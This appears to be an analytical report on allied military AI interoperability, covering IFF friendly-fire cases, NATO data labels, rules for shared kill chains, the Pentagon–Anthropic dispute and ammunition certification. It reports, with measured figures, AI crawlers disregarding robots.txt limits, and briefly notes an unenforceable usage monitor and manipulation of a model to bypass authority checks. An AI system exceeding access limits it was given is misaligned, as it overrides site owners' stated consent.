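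The board of inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a loss of power, and that the crew did not know about it. Ground staff had tested the encrypted mode before the engines started, and it had passed. A British missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft had not logged a fault either. Yet the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any challenge during the mission. There was a procedure for aircraft with failed IFF, but a crew could use it only if they knew about the failure.

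The battery had not loaded the codes for the simpler, unencrypted mode that coalition aircraft also used. Most of its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew had a poor picture of the airspace around them. The missile profile in the Patriot's computer was very broad because it covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the board thought it should have reflected the known Iraqi threat. The crew had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. The board noted that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

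Standardising the challenge and the reply could not have prevented all of this. The battery needed a rule for aircraft that did not reply, and its rule was to fire if the other criteria were met. The RAF's reviewing commander recommended that every aircraft exchange a challenge and reply with a control authority after take-off, and that the cockpit warning cover every way the IFF could fail. Both recommendations would also suit allied AI systems. A check over the working link after the mission has begun is more informative than a test on the ground, and a system that can no longer identify itself should report this to its own operator.

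#### More recent cases

The latest known case between partners also happened over Kuwait. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) reports that Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es on the night of 1 March 2026, by Washington time, during the US campaign against Iran. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East, gave no cause and announced an investigation. Press reports blamed a single Kuwaiti F/A-18, which Air Data News said may have fired three missiles, but the defence news site TWZ could not confirm this independently. No official finding on the cause seems to have followed, so blaming IFF or differences between the two countries' rules on opening fire would be premature.

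Forces that share equipment can still fire on their own aircraft. In December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an F/A-18 from its own strike group over the Red Sea. *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (Defense-Aerospace) reports that the faults included outdated IFF returns and missing displays for Mode 5, the newer encrypted mode. Problems with IFF and with Link 16, the network that shares aircraft positions, had gone largely unaddressed for weeks, according to Air Force Times (2025). CENTCOM's preliminary assessment of an F-16 lost on 4 December 2026 is that another US aircraft targeted it incorrectly, according to Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*. If one nation's forces make these mistakes among themselves, better agreement between nations can solve only part of the problem.

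### NATO's confidentiality labels

Mistakes do much less harm when the checking system can refuse to pass something on. NATO uses this approach for documents and other data. STANAG 4774 defines the format of a confidentiality label, and STANAG 4778 defines how to attach the label to the data it describes. A label contains a classification and the name of the security policy it follows, such as NATO's or one nation's. It can also list the nations that may receive the data. The attachment can include a digital signature, which lets a recipient detect altered data or a swapped label.

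The label does nothing by itself. Enforcement comes from a gateway, a computer that sits between two networks and inspects whatever tries to cross. Let c(f) be the classification of a file f and R(f) the set of nations allowed to receive it. For the network n on the other side, let c(n) be the highest classification it may hold and N(n) the nations with users on it. In simplified form, the gateway releases the file only if:

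c(f) ≤ c(n) and N(n) ⊆ R(f)

(⊆ means "is contained in".) Suppose a report is secret and its owner allows release to Poland and Norway. If the network on the other side has Spanish users as well, the gateway blocks the report. Nobody has to judge whether Spain would misuse it. If the label is missing or its signature doesn't match, a cautious gateway also blocks the file. This resembles an IFF challenge with no reply, except that the worst result of a mistake is usually a delayed report. (A delay can still cost lives if the report is a warning.)

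The gateway checks the label but can check the content only to a limited extent. An officer who marks a secret report as unclassified can send it straight through, and the signature will prove only that the officer chose that label. AI makes this problem more common because a model can produce a new document from many old ones, and somebody has to decide how to label it. The safe rule is to take the strictest classification among the sources and to allow release only to nations that appear on every source's list. But the list of permitted nations shrinks quickly under this rule. If three reports are releasable to Poland and Norway, to Norway and Spain, and to Spain and Poland, no nation is on all three lists, so a summary of the reports cannot be released to anyone. Staff under pressure will be tempted to relabel the summary.

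A gateway also cannot control a file after releasing it. For example, a gateway at the border can read the tag on the image marked as not for targeting, which Maven keeps out of its own targeting workflows, but it cannot see what an ally does with the image afterwards. The alliance could instead limit where such images go, so that the gateway releases them only to networks that have no targeting software. The gateway can enforce this limit, though it is cruder and would keep the image from some people with a legitimate need for it.

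### robots.txt

Website owners have a format for stating limits on automated programs, or crawlers, but the format includes no way to enforce them. A site can publish a file called robots.txt, which lists the parts that crawlers should not visit. It can set different rules for different crawlers, for example by admitting a search engine and excluding GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI. A crawler can read the file and visit the forbidden pages anyway, unless the owner has separately configured the server to refuse. *terms.txt* (2026) calls the file "a preference signal being asked to do the work of a licensing system".

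*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) measured what crawlers did under three kinds of instruction: a request to wait between visits, a limit on which parts of the site they could visit, and a ban. The results for some AI crawlers, as shares of full compliance, were:

| Crawler | Company | Wait between visits | Limit on parts of the site | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazonbot | Amazon | 97% | 100% | 100% |
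| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| GPTBot | OpenAI | 63% | 31% | 100% |
| ChatGPT-User | OpenAI | 91% | 13% | 100% |
| PerplexityBot | Perplexity | 93% | 90% | 20% |
| Applebot | Apple | 84% | 44% | 4% |
| Bytespider | ByteDance | 40% | 0% | 3% |

A company's promise to respect robots.txt was a poor guide to its crawler's behaviour. The study lists Apple as making this promise and Perplexity as not making it, yet Applebot complied less than PerplexityBot on all three measures. Some of the scores may rest on little data, since the bot-by-bot comparison included crawlers with as few as five visits under each instruction. Some breaches may also come from spoofing, where one program uses another's name. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) cites a study that found moderate compliance among AI bots and attributed some of the breaches to spoofing, and another that found the major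 AI crawlers generally respect robots.txt.

Comparable measurements for 2026 do not seem to exist yet. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) examines which crawlers start-ups' websites admit or exclude, but not whether the crawlers obey. The 2025 figures may therefore be out of date, particularly for companies that have since changed their crawlers.

Between April 2023 and April 2024, restrictions on AI crawlers grew from covering almost none of the text in the collections that *terms.txt* discusses to over 5% of it, and to over a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained sites. These restrictions are requests, and a site owner who wants to enforce them has to make the server refuse crawlers. Even then, a server that blocks GPTBot by name will admit a crawler that claims to be an ordinary browser. To prevent this, the server would have to require a reply that an impostor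 could not forge, as encrypted IFF does.

### Why some of these limits hold

Four conditions explain most of the difference between these cases: another party can observe the act, the rule is narrow, the response is fixed in advance, and someone can block a breach.

| Case | Observable act | Narrow rule | Response fixed in advance | Party able to block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | Climb or descent | Go the opposite way | Follow the advisory | None, though the other aircraft can reverse |
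| Friend or foe | Reply to a challenge | Give a valid coded reply | Clear for a valid reply, disputed for silence | None that can make an aircraft reply |
| Confidentiality labels | File reaching a gateway | Match the label to the network | Release or refuse | The gateway |
| robots.txt | Request for a page | Stay out of listed parts | None | The server, if its owner sets it up |

The conditions matter more when someone gains from breaking the limit. Collision avoidance works fairly well without anyone to block a breach because no crew gains from a collision. A company that ignores robots.txt gains data, so a request alone is weaker protection. Allies should therefore ask who would gain from breaking a limit before they decide whether to pay for a gateway. A limit on how often a drone reports its position probably needs only a clear rule. An ally has more to gain from breaking a limit on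 what its model may learn from shared images, and the owner of the images can observe little of the training.

The Tornado case suggests a further condition, that the automatic response should do little harm if the check is wrong. An AI system that receives no valid identification from another system could refuse that system's data or alert a person, but it should not treat the failed check as permission to attack.

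Several useful limits on allied AI systems meet all of these conditions. Suppose one nation's planning agent sends tasks to another nation's drones. The receiving system could reject any task outside an agreed area, any task of a type the two nations have not agreed on, and any task beyond the first 20 in an hour. None of these checks needs access to the planning agent's model. They would also limit the damage if the model were badly wrong, though it could still send 20 bad tasks an hour within the agreed area.

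Allies can also partly check some limits on judgement by requiring an observable step. A receiving system can require an officer's digital signature approving a strike, although it cannot check whether the officer thought carefully about it. The signature alone might mean only that the officer pressed a button, but the system can also count approvals. If 80 arrive from the same officer in an hour, the officer has spent an average of at most 45 seconds on each. The system could hold any approvals that arrive faster than an agreed rate until a second officer has reviewed them.

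## Conflicting national rules on a shared system

A connected system can hold a strike until an officer approves it, provided the allies agree that an officer must. *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question* (Oktenli, 2026) describes what happens when they disagree. Three allies link their sensors, software and weapons into one kill chain, the sequence from detecting a target to destroying it. The system proposes to fire, faster than anyone can review the proposal. The first ally requires a human to authorise each engagement. The second lets the system engage on its own inside an area approved beforehand. The third treats the same act as routine self-defence, which needs no specific authorisation.

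NATO's standards will get the target data to the weapon whichever country's rule applies. Oktenli worries that one ally's permissive rule will commit all the others, and that a cautious ally will learn only afterwards that it took part in a strike its own rules forbade. Responsibility could then fall on the state whose weapon fired, the state whose sensors found the target, or the commander whose network settings fixed the threshold, and nobody has decided in advance which. Between enemies, the usual fear is instead that one side will misread the other's automated response as an attack.

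A coalition commander could settle questions about conflicting national rules. But NATO's targeting procedure has deliberate phases with decision points for the commander, and militaries build autonomous kill chains to act faster than that procedure allows.

### Oktenli's proposal

Oktenli proposes four steps:

1. Before the allies field a shared system, each declares its threshold in machine-readable form.
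2. The system defaults to the most restrictive threshold declared.
3. It logs which threshold it applied at the moment of action.
4. Coalition exercises rehearse disagreements over thresholds.

The phrase "most restrictive" needs an exact meaning. Let rᵢ(c) be true if ally i's rule permits firing in circumstances c, which include the location and whether a human has approved. The system may fire only if:

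r₁(c) ∧ r₂(c) ∧ r₃(c)

If the second ally allows firing outside its area with human approval, the first ally's rule is the strictest everywhere and the system can follow it. If the second ally forbids all firing outside the area, no single rule is the strictest. The system must then require both human approval and a target inside the area, a combination that none of the three governments chose. The confidentiality labels had the same problem, since a summary of several reports could end up with no one allowed to receive it.

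### What the strictest rule costs

Suppose a radar detects a drone flying towards a supply convoy, and the system has 8 seconds to fire before the drone is too close to stop. The first ally's rule requires an officer's approval, but the officer needs 20 seconds to study the track, check for friendly aircraft and decide, so the approval comes 12 seconds late. The second ally's rule lets the system fire in time if the drone is inside the approved area, and the third ally's lets it fire in time anywhere.

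In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Oktenli recommends that a system pause before a high-stakes action and abort if authorization does not arrive in time. The drone therefore gets through. The first ally's rule allows engagements that a human has approved, but in practice it bans them whenever the window is shorter than 20 seconds.

Whether the ban is worth having depends on what the system is shooting at. Let p be the probability that the target is hostile, L the harm if a hostile target gets away, and M the harm if the system hits the wrong one. Assume that the weapon never misses and that nothing else would stop the target. If nobody can review the shot in time, holding fire does less harm than firing when:

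(1 − p)M > pL

If the target is 95% likely to be hostile (p = 95%), the strict rule is justified only when the harm from hitting a wrong target (M) is more than 19 times the harm from letting a hostile one go (L). In 100 such alarms, the rule spares five wrong targets and lets 95 hostile ones go. That is hard to justify for the convoy, especially if the most likely mistake is destroying an ally's unoccupied drone. The rule makes much more sense when the system is the attacker, because a supply truck that escapes today may be back on the road tomorrow and could be attacked then, while the wrong vehicle could be a bus full of civilians. The allies would therefore do better with separate defaults for attack and defence, since the strictest rule does little harm in many attacks but a lot in defence.

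They can also recover some of the missing time. A drone at 50 metres per second covers 600 metres in 12 seconds, so a radar that detects it 1,000 metres before the last point at which the system can fire, instead of 400, gives the officer the full 20 seconds. For a missile at 300 metres per second, the extra distance is 3.6 km. Alternatively, the officer can start the review when the radar first picks up the track. If that is 15 seconds before the system proposes to fire, the review ends 3 seconds before the last moment to fire, although the officer will have started with older information.

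The volume of strikes is a separate problem. In *Redesigning NATO's Targeting Enterprise for Peer Conflict* (2025), Mike Hart, a retired British air vice-marshal who works for the software company Oracle, argues that a war against an equal opponent would overwhelm NATO's targeting staff. He wants commanders to delegate authority in advance so that the alliance can carry out hundreds of strikes a day. But one officer could complete 500 reviews of 20 seconds each in less than three hours, though a full legal review takes far longer. Bursts are harder to handle. If ten drones arrive together and leave 60 seconds to respond, one officer can review only three of them, so the alliance needs four officers at their screens to review them all.

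The declaration should also set a minimum review time. Without one, an ally in a hurry could meet the strict rule by having an officer press "approve" after two seconds.

### Secrecy, context and vetoes

States keep their rules for opening fire secret because an enemy who knows them can operate just below the threshold. Oktenli's own work partly supports this objection. His July 2026 article in Global Security Review, *Allied Autonomy Is Creating a New Seam in Extended Deterrence*, proposes that allies publish "national authority profiles" listing what their systems may engage, what triggers human review and how to recall a pending action. It also warns that adversaries can learn an alliance's rules by provoking its systems and watching which ones respond. An enemy can therefore discover secret rules, but doing so takes drones and time that a published profile would save it.

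The allies could share declarations only with each other, or each state could run its own server that answers yes or no to a described engagement without revealing the rule behind the answer. A server can answer in well under 8 seconds. Allies would still infer the rule from enough answers, and jamming could cut off the server, so each system would need a stored fallback.

Defaulting to the strictest national rule also gives the coalition a new secret to protect. If every weapon waits for a 20-second review, an enemy that discovers this will plan attacks that leave only 8 seconds to respond. If each ally kept its own rule, the enemy would also have to find out whose weapons it was facing.

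A more basic difficulty is that many governments have no threshold to declare. Germany holds that the necessary degree of human control depends on the operational context and the weapon, according to the Lieber Institute's *Unity in Principle, Variation in Practice* (2026), and Britain asks for "context-appropriate" human involvement. A declaration could still be a table that lists kinds of target, places and levels of risk, and gives one of the four responses suggested in the Modern War Institute article for each: act, hand over to a human, hold, or abort. Any case not in the table would go to a human.

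But the system has to determine which row applies. If the table distinguishes between targets near a hospital and targets elsewhere, the system relies on a map that may be out of date. If it distinguishes soldiers from civilians, the system relies on the AI model whose judgement the table was supposed to limit. Some governments may also have left their position vague on purpose, and would have to resolve domestic disagreements before they could fill in the table.

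The objection that the strictest rule hands every ally a veto is partly a matter of numbers. If each participant has a 5% chance of forbidding a given kind of engagement, and the chances are independent, the chance that nobody forbids it is:

0.95³ ≈ 0.86 for three allies

0.95³² ≈ 0.19 for all 32 members of NATO

Allies with similar rules would agree more often than this, but a default that works for three states may leave thirty unable to act. A narrower version would count only the states whose sensors, software or weapons take part in that engagement. Planners could then avoid an ally's strict rule by not using its radar. This is fair if the ally mainly wants to stay out of the strike, but it doesn't help an ally that wants to prevent it.

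The third ally has a particular objection, because governments rarely let a coalition restrict their right to defend their own forces. A workable exception would let each state apply its own rule when its weapons defend its own units. The allies would need to define defence narrowly, for example as firing at an object within 2 km of the unit and approaching it. Otherwise the most permissive ally could describe almost any attack as self-defence.

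### National caveats

Coalitions have dealt with conflicting rules for decades through *national caveats*, the limits that a government places on what its forces may do under a multinational commander. During the riots in Kosovo in March 2004, in which 19 people died, caveats kept some NATO-led troops from helping control the crowds. In Afghanistan, Germany kept most of its soldiers in the north while other allies did the heavier fighting in the south. At the Riga summit in November 2006, allies agreed to help each other in an emergency despite their caveats, an exception much like the one proposed above for self-defence.

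These caveats applied only to the troops of the government that imposed them. A commander who could not send Germans south could still send Canadians. In coalition air headquarters, national representatives can also withdraw their own country's aircraft from a strike, which officers call "playing the red card". Under Oktenli's default, the strictest government's rule would also stop other countries' weapons.

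The nearest precedent is probably NATO's 1999 air campaign over Kosovo, in which allied governments could object to sensitive targets regardless of whose aircraft would strike them. French objections kept some bridges in Belgrade off the target list. The United States also ran some missions through a US-only chain of command, partly to protect the secrets of its stealth aircraft. If a shared AI system defaulted to the strictest national rule, the largest ally would have another reason to run missions separately.

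Automation removes some of the flexibility that made caveats tolerable. A contingent commander can telephone the capital, interpret a caveat generously or decide that an emergency has begun, but not within 8 seconds. Lin-Greenberg's *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* (2020) argues more broadly that AI may magnify the coordination and commitment problems that multinational operations already have. On the other hand, commanders have sometimes discovered a caveat only when a contingent refused an order, and with a machine-readable declaration they would at least know beforehand.

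### How far allied policies have diverged

According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, Australia's coalition partners have three policy formulas, all based on the same body of law. Gerald Mako's Lieber Institute article compares the main European positions. In September 2025, France, Germany and 37 other states said they were ready to negotiate on autonomous weapons on the basis of an existing draft text.

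| State | What it asks for | Joined the September 2025 statement |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Human control at all times, to a degree that depends on context | Yes |
| France | A ban on full autonomy; control over partly autonomous weapons can include their programming | Yes |
| United Kingdom | "Context-appropriate" human involvement | No |
| United States | "Appropriate levels" of human judgment | No |

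European allies disagree among themselves. Britain's position is closer to that of the United States than to Germany's, and according to Mako, the Netherlands and various Nordic, Baltic and eastern European members also prefer flexible wording. NATO expert bodies have worked with the phrase "meaningful human control", which the United States rejects, according to Oktenli. The allies would therefore have to agree on vocabulary before agreeing on a data format.

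#### The Pentagon's AI strategy

The gap widened in 2026. On 9 January Pete Hegseth, secretary of the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, issued an AI strategy memorandum. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He wanted the newest models in service within 30 days of public release, listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to fast deployment, and created a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute.

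Hegseth also ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services within 180 days, or by 8 July. The department must use models whose makers do not restrict lawful military applications. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) points out that AI then has to meet only the legal standard for force in general. It also notes that the strategy leaves earlier policy on human control in place, so commanders may interpret the combination differently.

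"Lawful" is also ambiguous on a system that three states share, because a strike may be lawful for the United States but unlawful for an ally that has ratified more treaties. But the clause governs the department's suppliers and does not stop the department from accepting an ally's restriction in a separate agreement.

Another part of the strategy, though, would help Oktenli. It requires programme managers to insist on modular systems, with interfaces documented well enough for outsiders to connect to them without the main contractor's help. He wants the check on authority to sit outside the AI model, so that an enemy can't bypass it by manipulating the model. A documented interface makes such a check easier to add, and the check can stay in place when the department replaces the model 30 days later. But the new model may make different mistakes, so an ally that based its threshold on the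 old model's accuracy should review that threshold.

#### The dispute with Anthropic

"Any lawful use" has already led to a conflict with a supplier, which the US District Court for the Northern District of California describes in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic, whose Claude models it had been using, to remove all its usage restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law did not anticipate the mass surveillance that AI makes possible.

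At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth called the concerns "understandable" but said the department had other vendors, who would never hold a veto over it. He set Anthropic a deadline of 27 February. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services. After Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk.

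The two restrictions existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see directly how the department used Claude, so it relied on the department to comply, much as a website relies on crawlers to respect robots.txt. The government version included a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but the monitor could not intervene, and Anthropic had no access to the scores.

The courts have split. On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, though the department remained free to choose its suppliers. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold a designation made under a different statute. The majority found "ample support" for the designation, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds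 Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) describes the ruling as a victory for Trump and the Pentagon.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the litigation was ongoing in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

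A government that won't accept limits set by a company may still accept limits set by an ally, since an ally has soldiers at risk and laws of its own. But the dispute could discourage suppliers from building in any function that lets anyone other than the user restrict a system, and Oktenli's proposal needs such a function.

#### The American case

American officials start from the danger of adopting military AI too late. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, thinks the department has historically used too little AI. Washington's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls on the armed forces to "aggressively adopt" it, according to the German Marshall Fund's *From Divergence to Cooperation*. If a rival's systems can find and strike a target in 8 seconds, a force that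 needs 20 may lose people a faster one would have saved. Many of those people could be Europeans, whom the United States is committed to defending.

There is also an argument about who should decide. Congress and an elected president make the rules for American forces, and a company that adds its own rules answers to neither voters nor commanders. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes the practical version of this argument for the America First Policy Institute: a military that depends on a supplier cannot plan with confidence if the supplier keeps control over lawful uses. At the appeals court hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. (The California court noted that the government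 had conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model.)

Under "any lawful use", the laws of war still apply, as do the testing and senior review that Directive 3000.09 requires for autonomous weapons. The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" is deliberately flexible, which can be sensible. In the convoy example, requiring human approval for every shot would let the drone through, whereas a flexible rule can allow the automatic defence and still require a careful review before an attack on a truck. Frequent updates can also improve safety if operators report faults within days and the supplier fixes them.

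#### The European case

The EU holds that humans must make the decisions about lethal force, keep control of the weapons they use and remain accountable for the results. The law of war requires an attacker to distinguish soldiers from civilians, weigh civilian harm against military advantage and take precautions. Germany regards human control as a legal consequence of these duties. On this view, a system that fires before anyone can exercise judgement leaves out part of the lawful process.

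Alliance politics gives the Europeans another reason for caution. A state whose radar contributes to another state's unlawful strike may share the legal blame and will certainly share the political blame. It may then withdraw the radar. Caution that keeps an ally in the coalition can therefore add more military strength than a faster weapon would.

In an assessment published on 24 November, Estonia's International Centre for Defence and Security (ICDS, 2026) judges that the United States has "cast aside many of the concerns" behind NATO's AI strategy, and that Europeans had assumed the American weapons they bought would continue to comply with the shared principles. It says Washington increasingly prioritises speed and rejects regulatory constraints, while Europeans concentrate on safe, transparent and accountable integration and do not value speed for its own sake. ICDS still wants Europe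 to deploy military AI faster and build a complete AI industry, so that Europeans can use advanced models without the United States.

That will take years, and until then European governments will set limits on technology they mostly don't make. Mako notes that even flagship European weapons programmes rely heavily on American cloud infrastructure and software, and questions how far Europeans can enforce their standards in such systems. The GLOBSEC US Foundation's *AI and Allied Defence*, which compares NATO's approach with the EU's, considers "unmanaged decoupling" a greater risk than competing approaches.

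The American argument is most persuasive for defence against fast attacks, and several European navies already use guns that engage incoming missiles automatically. In planned attacks, a 20-second review does little harm, so the European argument is most persuasive there. The hardest disagreements will be about situations in between, such as a mobile launcher that will fire on a city within a minute.

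#### The military exclusion in the EU AI Act

European law offers the cautious allies limited help. Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems placed on the market, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private company. National security remains the responsibility of each member state, so Germany, France and the other members each set their own rules for military AI.

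The EU AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it can still apply to the civil use of a logistics model that serves both an army and a supermarket chain. It does not cover a targeting model that only armed forces use, even if the model would count as high-risk if police used it. The European Defence Fund partly fills this gap by requiring meaningful human control over lethal decisions as a condition of funding. The condition applies to weapons the fund helps pay for, but not to an American system that a European government buys off the shelf.

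### Settling a disagreement or exposing it

When the collision-avoidance systems (TCAS) on two aircraft choose the same manoeuvre, they can break the tie by transponder address because the crews don't care which of them climbs. Governments care a great deal about whose rule on killing applies, and won't leave the choice to engineers or to chance. Defaulting to the strictest rule favours the most cautious ally in every dispute, even though it may look neutral. If the default were the weapon owner's rule, it would favour whichever ally brought the most weapons.

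Governments therefore have to choose the default themselves. Once they have, a standard can define the format of the declarations, require each weapon to check them before firing, and let testers confirm that the weapon holds fire when it should. A standard cannot produce an agreement about authority, but it can make it possible to apply one within 8 seconds, which a signed memorandum alone cannot do.

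Without an agreement, declarations would still show planners where the rules conflict. Software could compare them before a mission and list every circumstance in which one ally would fire and another would not. The allies could then change a rule, move a radar or assign the task to somebody else. A log made afterwards can tell the cautious ally which rule the system applied, but by then the strike has happened. (The log should also record the shots that the system held back, or nobody will know what the strictest rule is costing.)

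Exposing national rules can strain a coalition, because allies sometimes stay together by not asking awkward questions. A parliament that sees clear figures on what an ally's weapons may do on their own could vote to leave the coalition.

Exercises would show how serious this danger is. In February 2026, more than 200 people from Australia, Britain and the United States tested about 30 autonomous capabilities on Australia's east coast, according to Global Security Review. In earlier rounds, the three navies had controlled each other's uncrewed systems. At the next exercise, each navy could submit a declaration, and observers could record how planners handle each conflict the software finds. If planners mostly adjust a rule or the plan, then making disagreements visible does much to settle them. If they mostly disconnect the cautious navy's systems, the allies can share a network only for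 tasks on which their rules already agree.

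## Certificates accepted across borders

Allies can learn from a declaration when a weapon is supposed to hold its fire, but somebody still has to check whether it does. Connected systems can check some properties from the messages they receive, but not whether an AI model still recognises an ambulance in snow or whether anyone tampered with its training data. A sound model and a faulty one may send the same messages until they meet the conditions that expose the fault. For properties like these, an ally has to test the system before connecting to it or rely on somebody who has tested it.

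Under *mutual recognition*, each state accepts the other's certificates without repeating all the work behind them. Portugal, for example, accepts a Danish driving licence without retesting the driver. A receiving computer can check in milliseconds that a certificate is genuine and in date, much as a browser checks a website's certificate, but this establishes only who vouched for the system.

A state can safely accept another state's certificate only if both test against the same standard. Otherwise, the certificate doesn't show that the product meets the second state's requirements. The certifying state's testers must be competent, and free to fail a product that their own government wants to sell. The maker must also report later changes to the product, because the certificate covers only the version that was tested.

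### Ammunition

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the allies sent Kyiv their 155 mm guns and shells. A NATO official told Reuters that standardisation had been "good on paper but not so good in the field" (Business Recorder, 2024). Artillery shells should be an easy case, since they don't learn and the allies have worked on sharing ammunition since the early Cold War.

#### Shells that fit

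Ukraine's army fires nearly fifty models of high-explosive shell from seventeen types of 155 mm howitzer, according to Modern War Institute's *Guns and Ammo*, by Major Eric Johnson, a US artillery officer who worked with the American assistance group for Ukraine. One of the most common shells, the American M107, entered use in 1958 and can safely withstand only four increments of modern propellant, which comes five to a canister. A crew that loads the whole canister may wreck its gun, even though the charge and the shell are both compliant. Johnson reports many recorded cases of unsafe combinations damaging equipment, as well as deaths among the crews.

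This is the rally-point problem again. The guarantee that the shell will stay in one piece assumes a limit on the force used to fire it, but the standards for the separate parts make no one responsible for keeping to that limit. The Ukrainians eventually wrote down the missing assumptions themselves in a table of known combinations.

Devices built to the same message standard (STANAG) could still fail to work together. Ukrainian crews found that their American fuze setters, which program a shell's fuze before firing, could not set fuzes from another ally. Both complied with the STANAG, but the setter's software did not include that type of fuze and would have needed an update from the maker.

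Testing every combination is not feasible. In *The NATO Ammunition Interchangeability Challenge in the Land Domain* (European Security & Defence, 2026), Osman Tasman, a former secretary of NATO's army armaments group, describes a NATO staff study that counted more than 60,000 theoretical combinations from five producing countries. Testing one a day would take 164 years.

#### Safety and suitability for service

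NATO does have a common method for judging whether a munition is safe, which it calls the assessment of safety and suitability for service. US Army Test and Evaluation Command's *Joint Ordnance Test Procedure (JOTP)-001* (2013), which the American services adopted until NATO could approve its own general guidance, sets out how the testing works:

1. The assessors describe everything the munition will go through between the factory and its firing or disposal, including heat, humidity and the vibration of road transport.
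2. Testers expose the same rounds to these conditions in a realistic order, because damage accumulates. Humidity may do more harm to a round that has already spent days in a truck.
3. They examine the rounds, take some apart and fire others, generally at the most extreme temperatures expected in service.
4. One unsafe condition generally fails the design.

The last rule is strict because the samples are small. If one round in ten were dangerous, all 30 firings would still go well about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰). Under the procedure, testers who cannot afford a statistically useful number of rounds must make the conditions harsher, with a safety margin, so that a weakness is more likely to appear.

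A munition can be judged safe and suitable for service without meeting all its performance requirements, such as accuracy.

NATO standardises the evidence on munitions safety, but each nation makes its own decision about whether a munition is acceptable. *The Group on Safety and Suitability for Service for Munitions and Explosives* (NATO, 2001) describes a common baseline that is meant to give allies confidence in each other's equipment, while each nation remains responsible for its own. One reason, according to the American procedure, is that an assessment often applies only to the way one nation's forces intend to use the munition. The nation developing the munition must share its test methods, data and safety analyses with partners in a joint programme, or with buyers if the sales agreement provides for it. Every nation may then run further tests at its own expense. A new role for the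 munition, or a new platform to carry it, triggers a review of whether the existing evidence is still enough.

NATO's *Safety and Suitability for Service Assessment Testing of Large Caliber Ammunition* (2017) is a test guide for ammunition above 40 mm, including 155 mm shells. Differences between nations have persisted since its publication. In May 2026, the *Safety and Suitability for Service (S3) Seminar* run by MSIAC, NATO's munitions safety centre, included a lecture on the influence of national context and another on harmonising the assessments.

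#### Fourteen reservations

Admiral Rob Bauer, then the head of NATO's military committee, told Siebold of Reuters that 14 NATO nations had reserved the right to deviate from the 155 mm standard, and concluded that there were 14 different types of 155 mm ammunition. That may overstate the variety, since a reservation on one clause may not produce a different shell, and two nations may deviate in the same way. But Bauer was surely right about the motive. He compared arms makers to printer companies, which make their money on ink. A maker whose gun takes only its own shells has a captive customer. He said the price of a shell had risen from €2,000 to €8,000 since the invasion of Ukraine.

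Nations that follow the standard still often run their own tests on combinations of gun and ammunition that an ally has already reported as good, according to Tasman. Under STANAG 4425, they report which shells, fuzes, charges and primers they have fired safely from which guns. NATO compiles the results in AOP-29, which Tasman says is not a certificate of interchangeability. The edition he describes also lacked data on anything fielded after the mid-1990s, though NATO planned a digital replacement for 2025.

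The repeated testing limits what soldiers can share. In early 2023 the NATO Standardization Office and the US Army War College surveyed three of NATO's eight multinational battlegroups. NATO Review's *Turning standard ammunition into sharable ammunition* (2023) reports that leaders there believed national policies stopped them from exchanging ammunition. Some of these policies are real. For example, a nation may put a tank round through a long qualification process even if it meets the NATO standard and the nation's tanks have the matching gun. Other policies don't exist, although soldiers believe they do. According to Thomas Lauge Nielsen, who summarised the article for European Security & Defence, people at higher levels made the opposite mistake and assumed that the restrictions would lapse in wartime, which is almost never true.

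The allies do better with rifle ammunition. A nation sends a new design to one of two NATO test centres, in Britain and the United States, or to a NATO-approved national laboratory. If the design passes, NATO gives it a number and declares it interchangeable, and the crates carry a symbol that any ally's quartermaster can recognise. The maker then submits a production sample every year, or whenever production restarts. This arrangement provides a common standard, approved testers and a check on later changes, but it depends on cheap rounds and an agreed reference weapon, which heavy artillery lacks.

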